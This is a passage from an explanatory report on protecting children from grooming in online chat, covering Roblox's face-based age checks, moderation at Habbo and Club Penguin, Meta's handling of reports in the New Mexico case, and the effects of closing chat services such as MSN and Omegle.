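Roblox is the largest trial so far of face checks on children. Since January 2026, anyone who wants to chat there has had to pass a face check or show an identity document. Software from an outside company, Persona, places each player in one of six age groups, which the gaming site Stevivor lists as under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20 and 21 or over.

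By default, players can chat with their own age group and the groups directly above and below it. An 11-year-old can therefore talk to a 15-year-old but not a 16-year-old, and children under 9 need a parent's consent to chat at all. Roblox intends this to prevent under-16s from chatting with adults, according to its *A New Era of Safety* (2026).

Users took up the checks quickly. By the end of January, 45% of Roblox's 144 million daily users, about 65 million people, had completed one. Of those, 35% were under 13, 38% were 13 to 17 and 27% were adults, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026). These shares cover only people who wanted to chat and were willing to be checked, so we can infer little from them about the ages of the other 55%.

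The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing body, measured a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for Persona's software on users under 18. That is good by NIST's standards, although the average includes small children, whose ages are easiest to guess. Persona does not appear under its own name in NIST's August 2025 edition. An error of 1.4 years is still large when age groups are only two or three years wide.

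The bell curve from the earlier example gives a rough estimate of the effect. A mean error of 1.4 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.75. The software would put a player who has just turned 17, the exact middle of the 16–17 group, in the right group only about 43% of the time. It would pick the right group or a neighbouring one about 98% of the time, so letting neighbouring groups chat compensates for much of the error. But a mistake of one group is enough to break the promise about adults. The software would estimate that about 28% of players who have just turned 15 are 16 or over, and a player in the 16–17 group can chat with 18- to 20-year-olds.

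These numbers are illustrative, and Roblox has other checks that may correct some of the mistakes, but the complaints from players and parents fit the pattern. Rachel Hale, who covers youth mental health for *USA Today*, tried the face check twice when she was 24, once in a hotel room without make-up and once at Roblox's offices in bright light and full make-up. Both times the software estimated her age as 18 to 20, she said in the KQED podcast episode *Send Pics?*. She had also seen complaints from parents whose 12-year-olds were estimated to be 15, which removed parental controls that the parents then struggled to restore.

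Some players got round the check by altering their appearance or showing the camera somebody else's face, and videos offering instructions spread on YouTube and TikTok. Hale also saw talk of someone selling a child's account on eBay, in a listing that was later taken down. An account that has already passed the check as a child's is most useful to an adult offender. KQED's reporting doesn't show how common such sales are, and one listing is weak evidence of a trade. But the check only establishes whose face was in front of the camera on one day, not who uses the account afterwards, which is the weakness the task force described in 2009.

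Roblox adjusted the system in February. It gave adults one chance to redo a check and parents one chance to correct a child's age, for instance if the parent had completed the check by mistake. Limiting each to one chance makes sense because the estimates vary so much from picture to picture. Roblox also described software that monitors how people play and asks for another check when a player placed among younger children behaves like a teenager or an adult. This is the only part of the system that could detect a traded account, and its success depends on how different an adult's play looks from a child's, particularly when the adult is trying to seem like a child.

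Other changes loosened the limits on chat between age groups. Trusted Connections let older players chat across age groups with people they know, and Roblox said it would extend the feature to children under 13 in the following months, with a parent's oversight. It also said it would automatically connect children with a parent whose account is linked to theirs. Families had good reason to want this, since the original rules stopped many parents from chatting with their own children. But each exception gives an offender a reason to persuade a child to add him.

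Roblox's face check improves on the age gate by giving most children a reason not to lie. An 11-year-old who claimed to be older on Facebook gained access, but one who passes for 21 on Roblox can no longer chat with other 11-year-olds. Adults who want to reach children still have every reason to lie, but they now have to get past a face check instead of choosing a year from a list. An ordinary 40-year-old is very unlikely to pass as 12 by accident, and the check probably stops many people who would have casually typed a false date. It is unknown how many determined offenders it stops. Neither of Roblox's announcements gives the most important figure here, the number of adults whom the software wrongly placed among children. Even a perfect check on chat would leave other routes open, such as the connection requests that Australia's regulator found adults could still send.

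The checks also made games quieter, which annoyed players and mattered to Roblox's business.

### The Discord leak

The task force's last objection was about privacy, and a breach disclosed in October 2025 made that concern much more concrete. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, said hackers had reached data held by an outside customer support firm, including images of government identity documents from about 70,000 users. KQED reported that these users were in Britain and Australia and that the firm was 5CA, which has denied that hackers broke into its systems.

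The leaked images were of passports and driving licences, not face scans, although many people took the leak as proof that face scans are dangerous. Discord's contractor held these documents because users had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age, after the first check got it wrong or they refused to take it.

The usual reply to the privacy objection is that a service need not keep any data. Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation can run without storing the photograph or anything derived from it, and Roblox says that Persona deletes images and video immediately after processing them. This is a good answer for face scans, but users have to trust that the deletion happens because they cannot inspect Persona's servers.

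The reply is much weaker for documents. Every age estimator makes mistakes, so every service that uses one needs another way to settle disputes, most commonly an identity document. Roblox accepts documents and also lets parents make corrections. Character.AI and ChatGPT, which also estimate age before asking for stronger proof, face the same difficulty. Raising the pass mark makes it worse, because each adult the software turns away has a reason to upload a passport. A service that is stricter about children will therefore usually handle more documents, unless it can confirm ages without receiving them.

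Deleting documents as soon as staff have settled an appeal would limit what a thief could take, as would letting a parent, a bank or a phone company confirm only that a user is over a given age. Parents who follow their children's play closely told Hale they would skip the check and let their children play without chat. Hale worried more about children whose parents weren't paying attention, who would decide for themselves whether to show their face to a camera.

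Weak age checks remain common even where the law requires stronger ones. In January 2026, only 43% of British children whom a service had asked to prove their age faced a check that Ofcom considers highly effective, up from 25% in July 2025, according to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*.

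## Why did moderators and report buttons miss so much?

An adult who got past a service's age check and avoided its banned words could still encounter a moderator. Companies employed moderators to judge what software could not, and gave children a button to call them. NetFamilyNews, a site about children's lives online, describes two kinds of moderator in children's virtual worlds. Silent moderators stayed in the background, blocking offensive material and warning users, while in-game moderators played alongside children as characters and watched over them.

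Moderators can miss abuse for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Users may write more than the staff can read. The company may have designed the service so that abuse happens where nobody can see it, or so that a child's report leads nowhere. Managers may also know about the problem but decide that fixing it costs too much. All of these explanations came up when British journalists investigated Habbo in 2012.

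### Two months in Habbo

Habbo, a virtual hotel owned by the Finnish company Sulake, had about 10 million visitors a month. Its teenage users could chat in public or private and spent real money on furniture for their rooms. The minimum age was 13, but Channel 4 News found nine-year-olds playing there.

Rachel Seifert, a producer for the programme, spent two months on Habbo posing as a girl. ITV News' *Habbo Hotel children's site labelled a 'paedophile haven'* (2012) gives the girl's age as 11, while IOL, reprinting a *Daily Mail* report, gives it as 13. Seifert played 50 times and had similar experiences every time. Other users talked about sex in graphic terms, and within two minutes strangers were asking whether she had a webcam, would talk on MSN or Skype, or would undress.

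Channel 4 News also played the game at half past four one afternoon with John Carr, a child safety expert. Within minutes a stranger sent a friend request and asked about the girl's body, and users soon suggested moving to Skype or MSN. Carr said a moderator should have stepped in by then. These strangers skipped most of the trust-building that makes grooming hard to recognise, so a moderator reading the conversation would have had little trouble recognising it.

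An undercover test can't show how old the people behind the cartoon figures were. TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law, raised the question of how much of the chat came from teenagers. Some of it surely did. In *Why I had cyber sex with strangers on Habbo Hotel aged 13*, Hammond describes logging in with a friend to act out sex with strangers while the friend's mother was in the next room.

But adults were also using Habbo to find victims. Channel 4 News found two men recently convicted of sexually abusing dozens of children they had befriended there. One of them, Matthew Leonard, offered girls free furniture if they would talk to him on another service. He persuaded them to undress on webcam, then blackmailed them into further sexual acts. Police traced more than 80 victims, all of whom he had first contacted on Habbo, and he went to prison for seven years.

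### The arithmetic of 70 million lines

Sulake's chief executive, Paul LaFontaine, replied that the company filtered chat, blocked offenders and offered quick support to users who had uncomfortable conversations. He said its more than 225 moderators tracked about 70 million lines of conversation a day, at all hours and in many languages.

Even if all 225 of Sulake's moderators had worked every day, each would have had to read about 311,000 lines per eight-hour shift, or nearly 11 a second. Even at the exhausting pace of one line a second, Sulake would have needed about 2,400 moderators on duty each day, or 3,400 employees working five-day weeks. Assuming each cost €20,000 a year, the total would have been €68 million a year. Sulake's entire income in 2010 was just over €56 million, according to *Learning about Power and Citizenship in an Online Virtual World* (Buckingham and Rodríguez, 2013).

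So "tracking" must mostly have meant software, with moderators reading only a small selection. The size of that selection determines how much attention each line could get:

| Share of lines sent to a moderator | Lines per moderator per shift | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 311,000 | 0.09 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 3,100 | 9 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 311 | 93 seconds |

A moderator can recognise an insult in nine seconds, but recognising grooming requires looking at the surrounding conversation, for which a minute and a half is enough. Sulake therefore had enough staff to check the most worrying chat, provided its software picked out the right lines. Software can fairly easily look for a stranger asking a new user for a webcam within two minutes. Odd spellings and euphemisms would still have hidden some of this behaviour, as Holt notes in *Habbo's hotel has a pedophile problem*,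 but Seifert met it in all 50 sessions, which is hard to explain by the volume of chat alone.

### What Habbo's moderators acted on

Buckingham and Rodríguez collected 2,650 posts from seven Habbo forums between February and May 2012, just before the broadcast. Many came from users Habbo had banned. The researchers found moderation too harsh in some places and too lax in others. Users complained of bans for jokes, for entering a room they hadn't known was forbidden, or for reasons nobody explained. Habbo also had rooms where avatars could simulate sex, which minors were officially barred from entering, but nobody checked ages.

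Both problems make sense if moderators mostly responded to filters and complaints. A former user recalled in The Boar (2019), a student newspaper, that nothing happened on Habbo unless another user reported you. Users also said that rivals got them banned with false accusations and that Habbo didn't investigate. Those who appealed received standard replies, and one who had waited a week for an answer concluded that staff read the first three words and chose a response from a list.

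Buckingham and Rodríguez's evidence is better on how the system worked than on whether bans were fair, because they did not try to count the fair ones and banned users have every reason to claim they were innocent. The system depended on complaints, so sexual talk between two users was reported only if one of them, or a bystander, wanted it to stop. Banned users could return with a new account from another internet address. An ordinary child who was banned lost furniture and friends collected over months, far more than an offender who had put nothing into the account.

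Moderation failed partly because Sulake lacked the will to do more. It reassured parents that Habbo was safe while disclaiming, in its terms, any obligation to monitor what users posted. It also had years of warning. When the British site first opened, internet watchdogs complained that girls could trade online sex for virtual furniture, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cyber Hotel for Teens is a Hit*. After the broadcast, Sulake muted all chat for a time, and LaFontaine said it had added moderators and strengthened its filters, which it could presumably have done sooner.

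Even so, 225 moderators were a serious expense for a company of Sulake's size, and the case against its managers rests on what outsiders saw. The evidence for bad design is stronger. Virtual furniture gave adults something to offer children, strangers could contact a new user almost at once, and enforcement relied heavily on users reporting each other.

### What moderation achieved at Club Penguin

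Club Penguin, Disney's world of cartoon penguins for younger children, had a much better reputation. Chris Heatherly, the executive who ran it, described its methods in *Kids Online Safety, Club Penguin's Moderation Playbook*, an episode of a podcast on children's media (Redfern, Williams and Horgan, 2026). The site was also very large, with 200 million registered avatars at its peak, according to *Club Penguin*, the first half of the interview (Redfern, Williams and Horgan, 2026).

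Heatherly gave most of the credit to heavy filtering, immediate bans for the worst language, and a technique called "fake send", which showed a doubtful message only to its sender. Children who got no reaction to their trolling or bullying mostly gave up. Unlike with Roblox's hash marks, senders got no sign that their message had been blocked. But a child whose harmless message was hidden might have thought a friend was ignoring them.

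Heatherly said human moderators "could only respond" because players had far too many igloos, their homes in the game, to watch them all. In his account, the moderators' most valuable work was helping children who the site learned were suffering abuse or thinking about suicide, and it had little to do with catching groomers in conversation. He would be on the phone about these children on Saturday and Sunday nights. Disney's head of security, a former senior FBI official, had good connections to the police, and Heatherly believes referring these cases saved lives. Software can search for the word "suicide", but a person still has to decide what to do next and follow the case.

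Heatherly said predators were constantly trying to reach children on Club Penguin. He thinks grooming a child on the site itself was too hard, so they met children there and used changing codes to direct them to a less protected service. He called this the hardest hole to close. Club Penguin's moderators had the same blind spot as Habbo's, despite much stricter filters.

Heatherly gave no figures for staff or for grooming cases, so readers can't test how much safer the site was. He is also defending his own record, and he made the point about other services partly to defend Roblox, whose chief executive he knows. His statement that predators were always on the site is easier to believe, because an executive defending a site has little reason to volunteer that.

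### Why a groomed child doesn't press the button

A report button is useful only to a child who recognises that something is wrong, wants it to stop and thinks that telling the company will help. A groomed child often doesn't see anything wrong or want the contact to stop, because the offender seems to be a friend or partner and reporting would feel like a betrayal.

Secrecy can also be part of the attraction. Hammond and her friend knew they were being naughty and that their secret would be over if their parents found out. Her account is one person's memory and doesn't describe grooming, but an offender could easily exploit the same excitement.

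New Mexico sued Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, over harm to children. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records testimony from Benjamin Zwiebel, a state investigator of internet crimes against children, that blackmail over sexual images they have sent leaves teenagers with fear, anxiety, shame and depression. It also includes an assistant principal's account of a girl who stayed in the school bathroom instead of going to class while someone was exploiting her. A platform's moderators could not see the signs of distress that were visible at her school.

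Reporting a groomer can also mean admitting to breaking the rules. Habbo's published grounds for a ban included sexually explicit behaviour and sharing personal information, so a girl who had given Leonard her contact details had probably broken the rules herself. If she was banned, she could lose her virtual furniture and her friends on the site. Nobody has shown that this kept his victims quiet, but a report system that might punish the person using it is badly designed for dealing with grooming.

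Finally, children may expect nothing to happen if they report a problem, and they may be right. The Habbo users who received standard replies had learned this from experience. A 13-year-old can't be expected to be more persistent than Cheryl Coyle, a former primary school principal. She testified in New Mexico that she had spent so much of the school day reporting problems to Instagram on her pupils' behalf that she was "fighting with Instagram" when she should have been in a classroom.

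### Instagram's own count

The best figures on how much user reports miss come from inside Instagram. Arturo Bejar worked on security in the 1990s at Electric Communities, the firm Disney consulted about HercWorld, and ran Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram, partly because strangers kept making sexual advances to his teenage daughter on the app.

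Instagram's researchers surveyed users about the previous seven days. They called the survey BEEF, for "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback", and it covered about 238,000 people, as The Record reports. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that 51% of users had had a bad experience in the week. Only 1% of those had reported it, and only 2% of the reports had led Instagram to remove anything. For 10,000 users, that works out as follows:

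| In one week | Users out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Had a bad experience | 5,100 |
| Reported it | 51 |
| Got the content removed | 1 |

A company that judges its safety by reports therefore sees about one bad experience in a hundred, and that one may not be typical. Hiring more moderators would do little about the rest.

The table makes Instagram's reviewers look worse than they were, because a bad experience can be anything from a sexual advance to a photograph that makes someone feel ugly. Well over 90% of what users reported during Bejar's earlier years at Facebook broke no rules. In half of the cases that teenagers found most upsetting, the content looked harmless to outsiders. This matters for grooming because a reviewer who sees only the reported message may see nothing wrong with it.

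The survey's closest measure of grooming was unwanted sexual advances. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received one in the past seven days, though the survey did not establish how many of the senders were adults. Instagram's researchers first put the figure at 24.4%, and Bejar says they later revised it. NDTV instead describes the 24.4% as a share of those who had had a bad experience. If so, the two figures roughly agree, since 24.4% of 51% is about 12%.

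Bejar's evidence also suggests that children will use a better-designed system. At Facebook, his team worked with teenagers to rewrite the questions users see after asking for help. The new version asked what was happening, how the user felt and how strongly, and then offered help to match. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds finished the questions. By the end, 82% did, even though the new version had more steps. These figures cover only those who had already started the questions, and the early version dealt with bullying and harassment, so they don't show that more groomed children would come forward.

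Better questions also gave reviewers more time for serious reports, because fewer reports needed review when teenagers could say that somebody was merely being annoying. By the time Bejar returned in 2019, Facebook had dropped these tools and the team at Instagram had never heard of them. He testified that in September 2023 he and the teenagers he knew still couldn't find a way to tell Instagram that a private conversation contained an unwanted sexual advance.

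Meta replied that it had introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers (Michigan Public, 2023). It also published the share of rule-breaking content that it found before anyone complained, which was nearly 66% for bullying and harassment (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin Questions Facebook Whistleblower During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing*). Like Roblox's figures for Sentinel, that share leaves out content that neither the software nor a user found. Bejar would instead ask teenagers whether they had received an unwanted advance that week and, if they had sought help, whether they got it.

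### What Meta did with reports and repeat offenders

Lawsuits in 2025 and 2026 brought out the kind of documents and testimony that nobody had for Habbo. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. PBS News' *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) reports that the accusations included hiding what Meta knew about child sexual exploitation. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta's platforms were also a public nuisance.

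Biedscheid's findings suggest that Instagram was creating dangerous contacts faster than reports could end them. According to an internal Meta document from June 2019, 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "people you may know" feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Moderators could remove a groomer once they found him, but until then Instagram kept recommending more children to him.

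The judge considered these recommendations a greater danger than private messaging. He refused to ban end-to-end encryption, which prevents a company from reading messages, on Facebook, which he found few New Mexico teenagers used. He also excluded WhatsApp, which is encrypted, because it doesn't recommend strangers. Meta had already dropped encryption from Instagram, and he ordered the company to keep it off. He had a point about where contact begins, but a groomer who meets a child through a recommendation usually wants to continue in private, and a psychiatrist had testified that WhatsApp helped predators target children.

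Meta also sends reports of child sexual exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, which passes them to local police. In New Mexico, no one at Meta had looked at about three-quarters of its reports before they reached investigators, so police needed a judge's warrant to open the contents. They needed warrants more often for Meta's reports than for any other company's. Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's internet crimes unit, called most of Meta's reports "junk tips".

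The volume of reports explains why Meta used software, but not why it left the police, who have far fewer people, to be the first humans to read them. Meta argued that a shortage of police resources was a cause of the exploitation. Biedscheid disagreed, concluding that the company could not leave others to deal with the consequences of problems its own platforms had created.

The most serious allegation about repeat offenders comes from a separate lawsuit on behalf of more than 1,800 plaintiffs. IBTimes UK's *Meta 'Lied to Congress' About Risks on Kids, Refused to Enforce Protections* reports that Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that Meta had a "17x" strike policy for accounts involved in sex trafficking when she joined in 2020. An account could collect 16 violations for prostitution or sexual exploitation before a 17th led to a ban. The suit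 also alleges that Instagram long had no dedicated way to report child sexual abuse material, and Jayakumar said she had raised this repeatedly, according to dev.ua, a technology news site. These remain allegations, supported by extracts that the plaintiffs' lawyers selected. If they are accurate, understaffing is a poor excuse for leaving these accounts up, because Meta had already identified them up to 16 times.

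Less direct evidence, about how managers made decisions, supports the same conclusion. In October 2021 Bejar sent the survey figures to Meta's leaders. He testified that Sheryl Sandberg, then second in command, expressed sympathy for his daughter, that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, asked for a meeting, and that Mark Zuckerberg never answered. George Volichenko, who worked on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, told a court in Oakland, California, that his team had wanted break reminders switched on by default for younger teenagers. The team did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics were how long and how often people used the product. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) also reports Mosseri's answer that Instagram launches many safety features and tries to improve them over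 time. Since 2024 the reminders have been on by default for teenagers.

The break reminder has nothing to do with grooming, so Volichenko's testimony is evidence of Meta's priorities, not of how it handled reports. Bejar is a critic with a personal grievance who testified for New Mexico at the trial. But the internal documents from 2019 and 2020 don't depend on either man's memory. They establish that people inside Meta knew its recommendations were connecting groomers with teenagers, so a lack of will is much harder to dismiss as an explanation for Instagram's failures than for Habbo's.

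Biedscheid accepted that Meta had made significant improvements to teenagers' protections while the case was under way. He ordered it to keep them and to go further:

- Meta must disable every account of an adult who sexually exploits a child, after a single offence, and try to stop that person from opening new ones.
- A human being must review each report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.
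- Teenagers must have a clearly visible way to report unwanted sexual advances, in language that works for them, and Meta must respond promptly.

The last of these is close to what Bejar asked the Senate for in 2023. Meta said that it works hard to keep people safe, has been open about the difficulty of finding "bad actors", and would appeal, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*. The new safeguards apply only to children in New Mexico, and PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that Meta had no deadline for introducing them.

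## Did closing chat protect children?

Some companies closed chat, for a few weeks or permanently, instead of trying to make it safer with filters, age checks and moderators. Whether closing chat protects children depends on displacement, which is when users move to another, often less protected, service. Companies have little reason to track users who have left.

| Closure | What closed | What stayed open |
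|---|---|---|
| MSN, October 2003 | Free chat rooms in 28 countries | Paid rooms in the US, Canada and Japan, and free moderated rooms in a few countries |
| Yahoo, June 2005 | Rooms that users had created | Rooms that Yahoo ran itself |
| Habbo, June 2012 | All chat, which returned by stages over about a month | The rest of the game |
| Club Penguin, 2017 | The whole site | Nothing official, but fans ran copies |
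| Omegle, November 2023 | The whole site | Nothing, but similar sites remained |

### The dispute over MSN

Microsoft gave just under three weeks' notice that MSN's free chat rooms would close on 14 October 2003. Subscribers in the United States, Canada and Japan could keep using unmoderated rooms if they gave credit card details, according to *Microsoft kills chat to protect children*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In the free moderated rooms that survived, a designated user approved every comment before others saw it (Helm, 2003, *MSN Chat Closed*). Microsoft directed everyone else to its instant messaging program, MSN Messenger.

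British children's charities were delighted. Gillen reports in *Children's charities welcome closure of MSN chatrooms* that the NSPCC's Christine Atkinson said the closure would help shut "a major supply line for sex abusers". John Carr, who later tested Habbo with Channel 4 News, was then at another charity, NCH. He expected some children to give up chat rooms altogether and said others were already moving to instant messaging to talk to their friends. MarkJ (2003) reports in *Children's Charities Go Militant On Chat* that Carr also thought it would be strange for a company that couldn't make its service safe to keep it running because other companies kept theirs running.

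Mail & Guardian's *Rivals condemn Microsoft chatroom closure* (2003) reports that Freeserve, then Britain's leading internet provider, called the closure of Microsoft's MSN chat rooms "reckless" and said MSN was "simply moving the problem elsewhere". Rivals also accused Microsoft of presenting a commercial decision as child protection. But Virgin.net had closed its own chat rooms two years earlier because it believed that even moderators couldn't tell who a child was really talking to.

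Freeserve had a commercial interest too, because it was keeping its own chat rooms open. Its teen area was open only from 10am to midnight, with trained moderators always present, but users confirmed their age by ticking a box. A child who moved there from an unmoderated MSN room would probably have been safer. Freeserve's warning therefore depended on many children going somewhere less safe than Freeserve.

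The Liberal Democrat MP Paul Burstow objected more specifically that children would want to stay in touch with friends they had made on MSN, and that abusers exploit that need. Microsoft's notice period gave children time to exchange contact details and offenders a good excuse to ask for them. It isn't known how many children or offenders did so.

The two sides disagreed, in effect, about how many children would move to another service and how dangerous it would be. Suppose every child on a service faces the same risk, and when it closes, half stop chatting and half move to a new service. Total risk falls if the new service is less than twice as dangerous. If nine in ten children move, a service only about 1.1 times as dangerous cancels the benefit, but if a quarter move, it has to be four times as dangerous. This calculation is probably too optimistic because it treats all children alike.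 Those who follow an online friend to another service may be the ones most attached to people they have never met, and so the easiest to groom.

### What the evidence says about MSN's users

In 2003 neither side had data on how many children would move or how dangerous the services they moved to would be. The closest thing to a test came a few months later, when *UK children go online* (Livingstone and Bober, 2004) surveyed 1,511 people aged 9 to 19 across Britain between January and March 2004. Only 9% used chat rooms at least once a week. Livingstone and Bober thought this was probably a fall from the previous year or two, and attributed it to Microsoft closing its chat rooms and the arrival of instant messaging.

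They had no earlier figure of their own for comparison. The Cyberspace Research Centre had reported in July 2003 that one in five children aged 9 to 16 used chat rooms frequently, according to InternetNews' *MSN's Chats*. The two figures suggest a sharp drop, but they are weak evidence about the closure because the age ranges and questions differed.

Livingstone and Bober also asked people who had given up chat rooms why they had stopped:

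- 24% found chat rooms boring or a waste of time;
- 23% disliked not knowing who they were talking to;
- 15% preferred instant messaging or email;
- 9% said their parents had stopped them;
- 6% said the chat room had closed.

The last figure represents only about 15 people and comes from a question put only to people who no longer used chat rooms. The question would have missed children who lost an MSN room and moved to another chat room, which is the displacement Freeserve had predicted. The figure therefore doesn't show that closures made little difference.

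Among children still chatting every week, 27% used rooms open to everyone and 7% used rooms meant only for adults. Only 39% said that all their rooms had monitors. Many children were therefore in poorly supervised rooms after MSN closed its chat rooms, but they may have been using such rooms before, and many of the rooms it closed had no moderators either.

By July 2004 Techdirt was stating as fact, without giving data, that MSN's users had quickly moved to other chat rooms, many of them less carefully watched. *Should Cyberspace Chat Rooms be closed to protect Children?*, a 2004 paper, points out that nobody had established that closure drives children to more dangerous places, although it rejects the arguments for closure. It adds that the displacement argument assumes not all chat rooms can be closed. That assumption was safe, because other companies were keeping their chat rooms open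 and new ones were easy to start.

American arrest data cover a longer period, although MSN had kept paid chat rooms in the United States. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire surveyed more than 2,500 law enforcement agencies about arrests in 2000 and 2006. *Study: Enforcement spurs rise in Web sex arrests* (Associated Press, 2009) reports that sexual solicitations shifted from chat rooms towards social networks over those years as young people spent more time there. But most offenders arrested in 2006, three years after MSN's closure, had first met their victims outside social networks, mainly in chat rooms, according to NEJM Clinician. The shift towards social networks probably had more to do with children's changing habits than with any company's decision to close its chat rooms.

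### Yahoo closes some rooms

Yahoo took a narrower approach in June 2005, closing every user-created chat room but keeping its own rooms open. The Houston television station KPRC had found men using Yahoo's chat rooms to try to meet children or get explicit pictures from them. Some rooms had titles openly offering young girls to older men, and Yahoo listed them under education, according to Pinsent Masons. Several advertisers withdrew before the closure. *Yahoo Shuts Chat Room Doors* (Gray, 2005) reports that the company said it planned to bring user-created rooms back, but would not say whether the television report had prompted its decision.

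The closure removed an unusually dangerous feature. The rooms' titles showed offenders where to gather, and Yahoo's directory led other users there. The titles also made the rooms easy to find, so Yahoo could have looked for them without waiting for a reporter. But men who left these rooms could still enter the ones Yahoo ran, and there is no good evidence on how many did so or went to other sites.

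### Habbo goes silent

Sulake muted all chat on Habbo on 12 June 2012, as Channel 4 News prepared to broadcast its investigation. Habbo's users, unlike MSN's, had no notice, so they couldn't use the site's chat to arrange to meet elsewhere. Many kept logging in, and some held silent vigils in support of the site, according to the BBC's *Habbo Hotel prepares to let users chat again*.

The company brought chat back in stages, starting in Finland. According to *The Beginning of the Great Unmute!* (2015), on the fan site Habbox, players there first had to pass a safety quiz and could then use only about 850 approved words. Padlocks replaced any other word, which the writer said made conversation almost impossible. Other countries followed over about three weeks, and Habbo gradually returned to freer, filtered chat.

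Habbo is the only case with a figure for how many users left, and there is no figure for where they went. GamesBeat's *Habbo’s CEO calls for online safety coalition in wake of sex-chat crisis* reports that about 35% stayed away at first, but that the number of users was back to about 85% of the original by the time it interviewed LaFontaine, Sulake's chief executive. LaFontaine also put the current audience at about 6 million a month, which would be only 60% of the roughly 10 million before the broadcast, unless the two figures count users differently. GamesIndustry.biz's *Sulake* reports that Antti-Jussi Suominen, who became chief executive in 2013, said loyal users mostly stayed and newer ones left.

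The mute gave Sulake time to change the service. Sulake reviewed stored chat and found that 3.7% of users had taken part in inappropriate conversations. LaFontaine told GamesBeat that many of them misbehaved, left and came back under a new name. Sulake therefore made new accounts harder to open and required newcomers to earn the right to chat freely. This makes throwaway accounts less useful to offenders but also makes Habbo duller for children who have just joined. Suominen said the company also added software that looks for predatory behaviour over a longer period.

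A temporary closure can therefore bring children back to a safer version of the place they already know, which a permanent one can't. It is less clear whether the reopened Habbo was much safer. The figures come from executives trying to rescue the company, and nobody seems to have repeated Rachel Seifert's 50 undercover sessions.

### The copies of Club Penguin

After Disney closed Club Penguin in 2017, fans ran unofficial versions using stolen or copied code. The largest, Club Penguin Online, said it had seven million registered players by 2020, including more than a million who had joined during the pandemic. Reporters for the BBC's *Disney forces explicit Club Penguin clones offline* opened accounts there and found that several servers had disabled their language filters, players exchanged sexual messages, and many openly shared their Snapchat, Instagram and Discord names. Most of the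 staff were young, unpaid volunteers. Police arrested one man involved in the site on suspicion of possessing indecent images of children and released him on bail.

This is the clearest example of a less protected substitute for a closed service, but the number of children who moved to it is unknown because one person can register several times and the BBC could not verify anyone's age. Some of the demand came from adults. *A rebooted Club Penguin is giving millennials their first dose of digital nostalgia* (Manavis, 2018) describes another copy, Club Penguin Rewritten, as a place for people who had grown up with the original.

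Children were there too, including 14-year-old Kaden, who told the BBC that the conversations made him very uncomfortable. His father had assumed that anything called Club Penguin was fairly safe. A parent might have been suspicious of an unfamiliar chat site, but the copy benefited from the reputation Club Penguin had gained through Disney's filters and moderators.

Disney ordered the copies of Club Penguin to close and threatened legal action, and Club Penguin Online went offline. Disney could do this because it owned the name and the game, whereas Microsoft could not force another company to close its chat rooms.

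### Omegle and its imitators

Omegle, which paired strangers at random, had perhaps the weakest case for staying open. In 2022 it told Australia's regulator that it employed three moderators for video and one for text. It regularly had as many as 40,000 users at once, according to eSafety's *Statement on video chat service Omegle shutting down*. With that many users online, there would be one moderator for every 10,000 users even if all four were on duty.

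In 2021 a young woman known as A.M. sued Omegle for $22 million, alleging that it had matched her at age 11 with a man who then sexually exploited her. They settled on 2 November 2023, according to 404 Media, and Omegle closed days later. In a farewell note its founder, Leif K-Brooks, blamed attacks on the site and said running it was no longer sustainable, financially or psychologically. A week later he added a line thanking A.M. "for opening my eyes to the human cost of Omegle", Lawfare reports. In C.A. Goldberg's *Omegle.com Shuts Down Forever*, A.M.'s lawyers say the closure was a term of the settlement.

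After Omegle closed, users could still talk to random strangers on other sites. One of them, OmeTV, advertises itself as "your Omegle alternative", according to eSafety's *Stranger danger 2.0*. Semrush, a company that measures web traffic, estimates that OmeTV's website had about 28.8 million visits in February 2026. This shows that demand for random chat continued, but it doesn't show how many of the visitors had used Omegle or how many are children.

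In 2025 eSafety warned OmeTV's owner that adults were using the service to groom Australian children, and Apple and Google removed the app from their Australian stores. Australians could still reach the service through a web browser, according to The Daily Aus' *OmeTV removed from app stores over child grooming concerns*. Removing the app may still help, because a child who can't find the app in a store has to seek out the website.

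### When closing helps

Closing a feature is most likely to help when children have no close substitute, or when the substitute makes it harder for strangers to find them. Instant messaging made this harder than its critics acknowledged, because a stranger needed a child's address to send a message. Livingstone and Bober found that contact with people children had never met occurred mainly among those who used chat rooms, while most online communication was with local friends. But once a child had given out their address, instant messaging provided the private channel an offender wanted.

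The loss to other children also matters. In the survey, 58% of chat room users enjoyed talking to new people there. The London Internet Exchange, which connects internet companies' networks, argued in 2003 that demanding perfect safety would not achieve it and would only force companies to close useful services. This is a reasonable argument against closing a moderated service where harm is rare, but a much weaker one against closing Omegle.

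A closure also has to reach the children at risk. Ending a service for everyone does this, but a partial closure requires a way to tell children from adults. MSN required a credit card in the United States, which kept out many children and made adults less anonymous, though a child could borrow a parent's card. If a company closes chat only to minors, as Character.AI later did with open-ended chat, a child it mistakes for an adult can keep talking.

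## How did money shape what companies did?

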